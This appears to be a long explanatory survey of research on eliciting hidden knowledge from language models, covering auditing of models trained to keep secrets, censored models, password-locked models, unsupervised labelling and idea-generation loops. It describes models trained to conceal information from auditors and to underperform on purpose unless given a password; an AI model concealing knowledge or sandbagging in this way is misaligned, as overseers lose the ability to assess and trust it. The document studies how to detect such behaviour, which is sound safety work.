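Narrow training can make a secret too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the Taboo and user-gender models trained on little besides their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secrets, and methods that read activations looked unrealistically good on the Taboo models. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

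### What the auditor could guess

A smaller language model, the auditor, was told what type of secret to look for and then had to guess each one. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, of which only the best counted. In the baseline test, it saw one question and the tested model's response. In the other tests, it also received the output of an elicitation technique.

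Some techniques use only text. One supplies the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, on the theory that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects its own replies. Others fill the prompt with conversations in which an assistant reveals secrets, and others raise the sampling temperature.

The remaining techniques need access to the model's activations. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, which researchers can describe in words. A cruder technique is to add random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment.

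When the models answered ordinary questions, information from their activations helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of information from the original models, which had never learned the secrets, gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor. This control shows that the techniques weren't just supplying plausible guesses. The side-constraint model was a partial exception, since the original model could already decode some Base64.

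For direct questions about the secret, starting the model's reply and having it write the user's message worked best. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender models. Guessing gets the gender right half the time, so a score of 90% would mean that the technique revealed the gender in about 80% of cases and the auditor guessed correctly in half of the rest. Reading activations helped less. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so its activations may contain no sign of the secret.

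No technique worked well on the Taboo models under direct questioning. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the training, which had strongly suppressed the secret English word. Success rose notably when they combined the text techniques with a request for the word in another language. The failure therefore reflects how these particular models were trained, and other hidden knowledge may not be suppressed in the same way.

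The study is less informative about false alarms because the auditor always knew there was a secret and always had to guess. A stricter test would mix in ordinary models and let the auditor answer that it had found nothing.

### Secrets that nobody planted

A model learns a planted secret in one short round of training, from examples that all depend on that single item. A fact from pretraining, the long initial training on text, may appear in only a few scattered sentences. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely across a network and be harder to extract. Planted secrets also test only one reason a model may fail to give an answer, which is that it was trained to withhold it. A technique that overcomes this training may not help a model that has no such training but fails to recall the tenth king of Nepal.

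In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to elicit knowledge that had not been planted for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor some political topics, but the models occasionally answer truthfully, so they must have some of the knowledge. The test had 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers took more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check the facts.

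Only some of the techniques that worked on planted secrets carried over. Writing the start of the model's reply for it brought out more true facts, as it had with planted secrets. Having the model write the user's message had been one of the best methods on planted secrets, but here it made the answers less honest than using no technique.

The largest gain came from fine-tuning the smaller of two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten answers per question, the share of reference facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts. Examples written by the censored models also generally worked better than examples from Western models, so the facts can't have come from a Western model through the training data. Some of the facts are easy to guess, such as candles as a symbol of remembrance, but others, such as the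 Goddess of Democracy statue, are not. Together, these results are strong evidence that much of this information was already in the model.

It's less clear why the training worked. Fine-tuning on a standard set of ordinary chats also made the models more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best techniques mainly disrupt the censorship rather than encourage honesty. Because nobody planted these facts, there is no way to tell how many of the remaining 27% the model knew.

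### A few examples can unlock an ability

Fine-tuning is a boundary case of elicitation because it changes the model's weights. Better answers after fine-tuning are evidence of what the original model knew only if the training didn't supply the knowledge.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The hidden abilities included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers then tried to restore these abilities without the password.

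Fine-tuning needed very few good examples to restore most of the hidden performance. A single example was often enough on tasks with long answers, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete worked answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorise. Training on examples from one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

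Several approaches did worse. Training the locked model on a weaker model's answers raised it above the weaker model's level, but often left it far below its hidden level. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because it produced too few correct solutions to reward. Zhou describes the same obstacle. Training on examples from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked had little effect on the locked subjects.

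Gaps that arise naturally may be harder to close than these planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to bring back. In a test with small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the behaviour as those locked afterwards.

### Telling revealing from teaching

These results suggest that if a few examples restore performance on unrelated items, the model probably had the ability already, because the examples were too few and too different to teach it. If performance improves only on the kind of material in the examples, the training more likely taught the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the type of training isn't enough to tell which has happened.

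A positive result in this test is more informative than a negative one. In the password experiments, examples from unlocked subjects failed to restore abilities that the models certainly had. So when fine-tuning doesn't transfer, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may be the wrong ones.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. The model works through $n$ examples and predicts each answer before learning from it. Its loss on an example is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the right answer, in bits. Excess description length (EDL) adds up these losses and subtracts what the finished model would lose on $n$ new examples:

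$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before example $i$, $\theta^*$ for the final weights and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average loss on new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions. At first it gives the right answer a probability of 50%, a loss of 1 bit per question, and by the end it gives 90%, a loss of about 0.15 bits. If the jump comes after two examples, only those two add loss above the final level, and the EDL is about 1.7 bits. If it comes after 50 examples, the EDL is about 42 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but a model with an EDL below two bits probably had the ability before training. With random labels, the model never gets better at new questions, so the EDL stays near zero even if the model memorises the answers.

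Donoway and colleagues expect each further example to add less when training reveals an ability the model already has. They expect that the amount each example adds can rise at first when training teaches a new ability, because the model needs to see several parts of a task before it can do the whole. In one experiment, they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in advance. A later task that uses the skill then looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

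The measure depends on the training procedure. It also increases when the model learns the required answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. It can't show whether better predictions come from stored facts or from some regularity in the questions.

*Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is enough to store a preference for a certain kind of answer, but not a large body of facts.

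### Labels that the model chooses itself

Fine-tuning normally requires correct answers, but the 2021 report was about questions for which nobody has them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples. (They are a different team from the one behind CoT-Pass@K.) Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together and then fine-tunes the model on them.

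Like contrast-consistent search, ICM uses simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct. It also requires mutual predictability, which means that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D),$$

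where $I(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the examples are four claims: that Australia's capital is Canberra, that it is Sydney, that France's capital is Paris, and that it is Lyon. If the Canberra and Paris claims are labeled true and the others false, the model can easily predict each label from the rest. Labeling the Canberra and Lyon claims true and the others false breaks no logical rule, but the model would predict these labels badly because they follow no obvious concept. Labeling all four claims true would make the labels very predictable, and the logical rule is there to prevent this.

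Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds up the set step by step:

1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to remove them.
4. It keeps the result if the score $U$ has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount $d$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time.

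Accepting some bad steps early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a 5-point drop at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. It can also revisit and correct old labels.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on judging solutions to GSM8K math problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies (Alpaca). They also tested it on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning on different labels, with contrast-consistent search (CCS) for comparison.

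| Task | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not given |

ICM came within about a point of the true labels on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the blog posts. Each label in Alpaca is one crowdworker's opinion, and ICM matched the majority view of four people better than those labels did. Human annotators labeled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly, so a method that relied on their labels would have missed much of what the model could do.

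A model might do well simply because it tolerates some wrong labels. To test this, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. ICM's labels worked considerably better as examples in a prompt. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on tasks about people's opinions, where ICM's labels again did about as well as true ones (71.7% and 71.2% on one survey dataset).

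This control rules out simple tolerance of errors, but it doesn't show that coherent labels are more likely to be true. ICM's mistakes probably follow a pattern that the model can easily predict, and such mistakes may reduce its accuracy less than random ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence should improve accuracy, assuming that the pretrained model is a good starting guess about how the data behave. The argument depends on the quality of that guess, which can favour popular misconceptions.

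ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

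Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods get most of the same gain. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing it the task and the answer format. Using the model's own predictions as new examples, while enforcing the logical rules, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

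They also found problems with the original experiments. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule relied on the answer key, because it required all the wrong answers to a question to receive the same label, and likewise all the right ones. If the model recognised one obviously wrong answer, the rule could supply the correct labels for several others. ICM's 90.9% on that benchmark is therefore not an unsupervised result. The prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the untrained models' scores and made the gains look larger.

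When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Wen's team confirmed that the settings matched the paper's. Without correct labels, a user would have no reliable way to stop the search at the right moment.

The comparison with true labels also depends on the amount of training. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, true labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while accuracy with the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed flat or collapsed. They take this to mean that longer training starts to teach the model new things, which its own labels can't do. They didn't test ICM itself with that many examples.

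Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised prompts and probes under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The methods included a relative of ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. One set of tests mixed mathematics with political value statements that have no right answer. The methods were about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics, so their confidence would be a poor guide to what a model knows.

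Another test was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. A little supervision on easy questions can therefore help more than a large set of unlabelled hard ones, although the same probe reached only 0.67 with the smaller model.

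Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods would pick up a more prominent feature instead of truth, as Farquhar and colleagues had found for contrast-consistent search. When the mathematics prompts included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect. When the prompt asked which of a set of political claims were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy.

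## Feeding a model's outputs back to it to produce new ideas

A model may store two facts but not the conclusion that follows from them. If it has learned that Walter Burley Griffin was born in November 1876 and that Canberra was founded in March 1913, it can work out that he was 36 at the time, even if nothing in its training text mentions this. A model trained on the writing of every scientific field may also hold facts that together suggest something more useful, such as a new treatment or proof. Several people have tried to find such connections by feeding a model's outputs back to it.

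### The daydreaming loop

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming*, describes a simple version. The inspiration is the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that become active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. The loop has four steps:

1. A program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. A generator model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious. The sample prompt asks, for instance, whether they represent a similar problem in different fields.
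3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where later draws can combine them with other concepts.

The model's weights can stay fixed, since only the store has to grow. A store of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs, and each idea added to it creates at least 1,000 more, so the loop won't easily run out of pairs. The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it's easier to laugh at a pun than to make one.

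Most pairs yield nothing useful, which makes the loop expensive. Gwern guesses from the human example that background search might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but he also says a good system might cost about 100 times as much per task. Few users would pay either price for an occasional insight. He therefore expects AI companies to run such loops themselves and train cheaper models on the results. Competitors would find it hard to copy those ideas by questioning the model, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

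The essay proposes the loop but reports no test of it. It starts from the puzzle of why language models had never produced a real breakthrough. That premise became outdated in 2026, when AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

*Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, by Sean Goedecke, describes his attempt to build something similar with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models tended to find vague links between concepts. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, they might suggest touch screens that use the networked nature of fungi, without explaining how that would work. The results improved when he limited the concepts to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem to solve. He also had to choose a problem he knew well, because he couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in other fields.

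Goedecke had trouble getting a model to produce varied facts to combine. Repeatedly asking for "a concrete fact" produced the same small set, and he found no prompt that reliably produced a random one. He instead asked for twenty facts about one discipline at a time and joined the lists by hand. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same problem in the KnowSum tests, where it produced nearly identical lists of theorems. A crawl such as GPTKB could supply more varied facts.

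Even when the store is varied, the program should pick items from it rather than letting the model choose. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave two models a list of about 2,500 ideas from machine-learning papers and asked each model 300 times for a new but workable combination of three. They shuffled the list every time, but the models kept choosing from the same narrow range of ideas.

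Goedecke reports that his prototype produced a few promising ideas that were new to him. He didn't compare them with ideas from simply asking a model about the same problem, so it's unclear what the loop contributed.

### Starting from a few examples

Pipelines that generate training data have long used a similar loop. Self-Instruct (Wang et al., 2022) began with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. It showed GPT-3 a few tasks from the pool, had the model write new ones, discarded those that closely resembled existing tasks, and added the rest to the pool. This produced about 52,000 instructions.

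*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) starts with only three examples. A base model writes first drafts, and an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow requests, then corrects each draft separately. Base models make more mistakes than instruction-tuned models, but their outputs vary more. For school mathematics problems written by Llama-3.1-70B, the average cosine similarity between two problems was 0.31 for the base model and 0.42 for the instruction-tuned one, where a lower score means more variety.

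In one draft, 45 students go on a trip in buses that hold 23 each. The base model proposed renting one bus and putting the other 22 students in the school's van. The second model added that the school had no van and changed the answer to two buses.

To test the data, Zhu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 1,000 generated problems and gave it 500 questions from GSM8K. It scored 21.8% before this training. Afterwards, its score depended on which models had written and corrected the problems:

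| First draft | No correction | Corrected by Llama | Corrected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama instruction-tuned model | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |

Varied drafts from the base model added four or five points in every column. Correction added seven or eight points with Llama and about 13 with GPT-4o. It is fair to call the base model a key reason for the method's success, as Zhu and colleagues do, but correction contributed more.

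The advantage of base-model drafts disappeared when the researchers had about 100 real examples to draw on instead of three. This suggests that the base model mainly contributed variety, which a larger set of examples can also provide. The small model improved by learning from larger ones, but these results don't show that the larger models produced knowledge they didn't already have.

### What repetition can and can't add

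A loop that feeds a model's outputs back to it can reveal only so much about the world. Let $X$ be an unknown fact, $W$ the model's weights, $S$ the seed (including all the prompts), and $R$ the random draws made during sampling. Everything the loop writes, $Y$, is computed from $W$, $S$ and $R$, even after 10,000 rounds, because the text fed back into the model came from the same three sources.

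The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$, on average. The result of a computation can't carry more information about $X$ than its inputs do, and the random draws are independent of everything else. Therefore

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;W,S,R) = I(X;W,S) + I(X;R \mid W,S) = I(X;W,S).$$

The last step holds because $I(X;R \mid W,S)$ is zero, so the outputs carry no more information about the world than the weights and the seed together. Using the same model as the critic doesn't change this, because it computes its verdicts from the same weights. A critic with different weights or a web search does add outside knowledge.

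A checker with outside knowledge can also add information by choosing among the outputs. If it picks one of $N$ outputs, its choice $J$ has $N$ possible values and so carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits:

$$I(X;Y_J) \le I(X;W,S) + \log_2 N.$$

Picking out one of 1,024 outputs takes 10 bits of information. Suppose a safe has 1,024 possible codes. A model with no information about the safe can list them all, and someone who tries each one will open the safe. The model's list contained the right code, but all 10 bits needed to identify it came from trying the codes on the lock.

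Each further round of 1,024 outputs can add up to another 10 bits, so 100 rounds can add at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. A checker that marks every output right or wrong can add more, up to one bit per output. But if only 1% of outputs are right, each mark provides about 0.08 bits on average, or about 83 bits for all 1,024.

Feeding a model only its own outputs adds no information about the world, but the results can still be useful. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but anyone who needs the factors still has to find them. A mathematical proof likewise makes explicit what the axioms already imply, so a fixed model can solve a problem that has been open for decades, even though it learns nothing new about the world. In medicine or physics, a loop can derive a hypothesis from what the model has learned, but if that knowledge doesn't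 settle whether the hypothesis is true, someone has to do an experiment.

*Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) includes a small demonstration of how computation can help without new information. The questions required combining many invented records, for example to count how many different items appeared across all of them. A weak model that could look up 12 search results answered 34.4% of the questions correctly. When a program had first combined the records and stored the results, the model answered 52.2% correctly. When given all the original records, which contained everything it needed, the same model answered 45.6% correctly. On real documents, with a more capable model and a better search method, combining the information in advance made no difference.

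### A model that reads only its own text

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tested what happens when a base model continues its own writing with no task. Each run started from a single sentence and lasted 4,500 tokens. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, then rated short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, for connecting distant parts of the text, and for coherence. These are some of the results for the main model:

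| What was added to the loop | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| A penalty for repeating tokens | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| The penalty, and earlier text from the same run every 150 tokens | 1.51 | 1.39 | 3.68 |
| The penalty, and a change of subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |

Without any help, the model soon began repeating itself. In one run it wrote "Highly recommended." for about two thousand tokens. Inserting the model's own earlier text produced no more variety than the penalty alone. Inserting changes of subject did produce more, but these were four sentence openings written by Ono Filho, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", rather than the model's own output.

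Much of the apparent gain in connection came from copying. Because the four openings repeated in a fixed order, the model often repeated what it had written earlier after the same opening. The judge saw only the previous 600 tokens, so it sometimes rated an old passage as a surprising new one. Among passages that weren't mostly copied, the change of subject still raised surprise by 1.19 points over the penalty alone. It raised connection by only 0.71 points, compared with 2.37 when the copied passages were included.

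The gains also didn't produce a better text overall. When the judge read whole runs, no version averaged above 2.5 out of 10 on any measure, and the interrupted runs read like a series of fresh starts.

In a second experiment, the model wrote rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, a task that a program could score. With a new suggestion inserted every 300 tokens, it produced 5.1 distinct working rules per run, compared with 1.8 without suggestions. But the best rule was no better than the best one written without suggestions, and neither version beat a standard packing rule in more than one of 20 runs.

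Making the sampling more random also has limited value. *ReMIND* (2026), a system inspired by dreaming, relies on it for new ideas. A "wake" model answers at a low temperature, a "dream" model answers at a high one, and a separate judge extracts any new idea. Ono Filho used a different method to push a model towards less likely tokens. This roughly doubled the share of four-token sequences that didn't occur in the model's training text, but the ideas were not detectably different from those that ordinary sampling produced.

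Another risk of the daydreaming loop is that a mistake that gets past the critic goes into the store and can shape later ideas. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested a related problem with an assistant built on Claude Opus 5.5. The model's weights stayed fixed, but every night the assistant rewrote its written memory from a transcript of the day's conversations. Zou altered up to 40% of the transcript before each rewrite to see whether dreamlike distortion would help the assistant apply what it had learned to new tasks.

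Altering the transcripts didn't help in any version. When the alterations were passages or words from *Moby-Dick*, the model identified them as out of place, and its recall of the conversations hardly changed. When they were mostly plausible wrong details, its recall fell from 76% to 60%. The model often stored the wrong detail even if the right one appeared elsewhere in the transcript. In such cases it answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% under normal conditions. Zou planted these errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many a loop would produce by itself. But a critic built on the same kind of model would probably also reject nonsense and accept plausible mistakes.

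### Carefully chosen seeds compared with random ones

If a loop depends on its seed, a well-chosen seed should work better than a random one. Choi and Song (2026) tested this on 30 machine learning research problems in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*. They collected 1,167 short descriptions of methods from 446 published papers to use as seeds. GPT-5 then proposed a solution to each problem under four conditions: no seeds, 21 seeds from the problem's own field, 21 chosen for their relevance from across seven fields, and 21 drawn at random.

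Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the proposals from 1 to 5 on novelty, validity (whether the method addressed the actual problem) and coherence (whether the method's parts fitted together). It could search a database of scientific papers up to ten times to judge novelty.

| Seeds | Novelty | Validity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| Same field | 4.07 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Chosen across fields | 4.13 | 4.97 | 3.33 |
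| Random | 4.13 | 4.97 | 3.33 |

The judge also compared proposals in pairs. For novelty, it preferred proposals made with the chosen cross-field seeds to those made without seeds in 18 of 30 pairs, to those made with same-field seeds in 20 of 30 (with one tie), and to those made with random seeds in 14 of 30. None of these differences is statistically significant, although the comparison with same-field seeds comes close ($p = 0.06$).

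Choi and Song conclude that models benefit from seeing a variety of methods but make little use of the reason for choosing them. The results fit the second claim, though a test on 30 problems could have missed a moderate advantage for chosen seeds. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because random seeds were never compared directly with no seeds and the average novelty score rose by only 0.16 points. Coherence fell by 0.30, and coherence scores varied about as much between proposals as novelty scores did, so there is better evidence that the seeds reduced coherence than that they increased novelty.

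The choice of seeds clearly affected how often the model credited a seed that its proposal didn't use, which happened for eight problems with random seeds and only one with chosen seeds. Even the random seeds were machine-learning methods, so they were far from arbitrary. They also came from published papers, so any benefit from them would come partly from outside information rather than from a connection already in GPT-5's weights.

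Choi and Song also tried a feedback loop. If a proposal scored below 4 for novelty, the model received the judge's comments and tried again. With chosen seeds, 28 of the 30 proposals passed on the first attempt, so only two needed the loop.

### Combining ideas from different fields

Zahn and colleagues argue that dreaming is valuable because it combines memories from unrelated areas. They tested this with two systems, only one of which keeps the model fixed.

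DREAMS trains a model on generated material that links different fields. With enough trainable parameters, this raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 5.6 points. Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed no clear gain, and a Mistral model with 7 billion got worse in all nine tests. Because DREAMS changes the weights, these results show the effects of training and provide little evidence about what knowledge a fixed model already contains.

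In a related test, Zahn and colleagues put 20 cross-field connections into the prompts of two fixed models. One model's accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and the other's rose by 2.6, which could be chance. The test questions included ordinary chat requests, so the connections may have been a distraction.

SAPIENCE is much closer to the daydreaming loop. It stores scientific findings as short statements and shows groups of statements from different fields to a fixed model, Claude Sonnet. The model looks for shared mechanisms, and the program stores any connections it finds as new statements. In one example, a finding about how drugs bind to proteins and another about how materials change phase both involve a threshold beyond which many parts change together.

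An earlier analysis reported an accuracy of 85.7% for this method and 64.3% for a baseline. Zahn and colleagues retract that result because the two figures came from different kinds of measurement. In a matched test, the judge accepted 100% of the connections from cross-field combination, 93.3% of those from asking the model directly, and 100% of those within a single field. Because the judge accepted nearly everything, its ratings can't show that one method is better than another.

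The judge accepted the connections for all five pairs of fields when they carried the correct field names, and for at most one of the five when the names were shuffled. This shows that the connections were about the intended fields, but not that they were new or important.

In another test, the judge rated 46.7% of connections between related fields as genuine, and 44.0% of those between supposedly unrelated fields. Zahn and colleagues suspected that the unrelated fields had too much in common. When they chose more distant pairs, such as medieval history and the motion of galaxies, the share rated genuine fell to 8.9%. They take the drop as support for their method, and the original control fields may indeed have been too similar. But a judge might also reject a link between medieval history and galaxies just because the pairing sounds absurd. Such a judge would be a poor critic for a loop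 in which, as Gwern suggests, the most far-fetched pairs may be the valuable ones.

The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. On 15 problems that called for a new connection, the judge found a genuine and novel connection in none of the answers from Anthropic's smallest model, four of those from its middle model and eight of those from its largest. A second judge, GPT-5, ranked the three models in the same order.

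### What judges of novelty reward

One way to avoid a judge model is to measure how far an idea lies from existing work. Artiles and colleagues turned each combination of three ideas into a short article and compared it with summaries of real papers by cosine similarity. Random combinations scored as the most novel but also as the least coherent on a second measure, which counts how many of the three ideas appear together in a real paper. A loop that selected ideas by only one of these measures would go wrong, since the first favours nonsense and the second favours what people have already published.

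Artiles and colleagues therefore trained one small model to recognise ideas that fit together and another to estimate which combinations researchers would naturally think of. They then selected combinations that scored high on the first and low on the second. The selected combinations were more varied than the large models' suggestions and shared more ideas with real papers, yet were further from existing work. Nobody has tested whether any of them would lead to useful research.

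Judge models can weigh an idea's novelty against whether it makes sense, but they tend to favour unusual combinations of technical parts. In a worked example from Choi and Song, the judge rated the proposal with cross-field seeds higher for novelty because it combined an uncommon training objective with a method from robotics. It rated the proposal without seeds higher for validity and coherence, partly because the seeded proposal lacked an explanation of how its parts would connect. The judge's searches had also missed active research on closely related methods.

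Human readers broadly agree with judge models about surprise, at least in fiction. Ono Filho had three people rate 63 passages without knowing how the model had produced them. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.58, and they too found the interrupted texts more surprising than the uninterrupted ones. They disagreed with the judge on coherence, giving the highest ratings to the uninterrupted texts. The passages came from an early version of the experiment, in which some of them included the inserted sentences. The readers did not rate connection.

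Testing whether a method can rediscover known findings is unreliable, because those findings are probably in the model's training data and it may reproduce a connection from there instead of inferring it. Zahn and colleagues propose giving the system only findings from before a certain date and checking its suggestions against later discoveries. Those discoveries must also come after the model's training data, so researchers have to wait for them to be made.

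## Which controls separate real gains from artefacts

Waiting for someone to make a discovery is one of the slowest controls. Most of the others are quick, but researchers tend to use only one or two. For each source of false gains, the table lists a control that would expose it, experiments that used that control, and experiments that don't report using it.

| Source of false gain | Control | Used in | Missing from |
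|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt favours common answers | Random weights, a constant guess, or the question without its subject | Zhong and colleagues; Cao and colleagues | El Hamdani and colleagues |
| The seed or the technique supplies the answer | The same material with a model that lacks the knowledge | Cywiński and colleagues; Calderon and colleagues | Choi and Song |
| Labels teach the probe | A control task, or another model's activations | Hewitt and Liang; Ashuach and colleagues | *Inside-Out* |
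| Many tries hit the answer by luck | As many tries without the aid | Xia and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
| The method spends more | A simpler method with the same budget | *Thinking to Recall* | GPTKB 2.0 |
| The count includes errors | Outside sources | GPTKB 2.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| The judge has a taste | Blind grading with order, length and style equalised | Choi and Song (order only) | Goedecke |
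| Runs differ by chance | Repeated runs of the whole pipeline | Giordano and Razniewski | Hu and colleagues |

A missing control leaves the size of a gain uncertain, but it doesn't show that the gain is false.

The right controls depend on the case. With a fixed list of facts and an answer key, as in LAMA, an experimenter can calculate what guessing would score. A crawl has no key, so people can check a sample of what it returned but can only estimate what it missed. Planted secrets come with both a key and a clean model for comparison. New ideas have no key, so someone has to judge whether each idea is new and makes sense, which makes random seeds an especially useful comparison.

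The controls a method needs also depend on its access to the model. Methods that work only with text mainly need controls for hints in the prompt and for lucky tries. Methods that read activations usually learn from labelled examples, so they also need a check on what they learned from the labels.

### Equal budgets

Much of the evidence on equal budgets comes from multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. Five agents that talk for three rounds make about 15 calls, so a comparison with one call can't show whether the talking helped or just the extra calls. People usually test these systems on reasoning problems, but extraction pipelines have the same weakness.

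*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies. It covered 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single greedy answer and the study also gave a score for several independent answers combined, for example by majority vote. In 53 of the 123, the multi-agent system had no lead over the combined answers. Only about 15 of those 53 systems had beaten the single greedy answer by more than chance would explain.

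Choi and colleagues (2025), a different team from Choi and Song, compared a debate among five agents with a majority vote over the answers the same agents gave before debating. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and the vote 74.7%. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but it was 3.2 points less accurate than the vote and used more computation.

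Budgets are rarely exactly equal, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require them to be. Claiming a gain requires a baseline whose budget is at least as large as the method's, while a baseline whose budget is no larger is enough to rule a gain out. The experimenter should decide which resource to match before seeing the results, because two methods can use the same number of tokens and still differ in cost, time, number of samples or use of outside tools. For an extraction pipeline, the experimenter should include the tokens used for filtering and merging in the total, and also record the resources used to try out earlier prompts.

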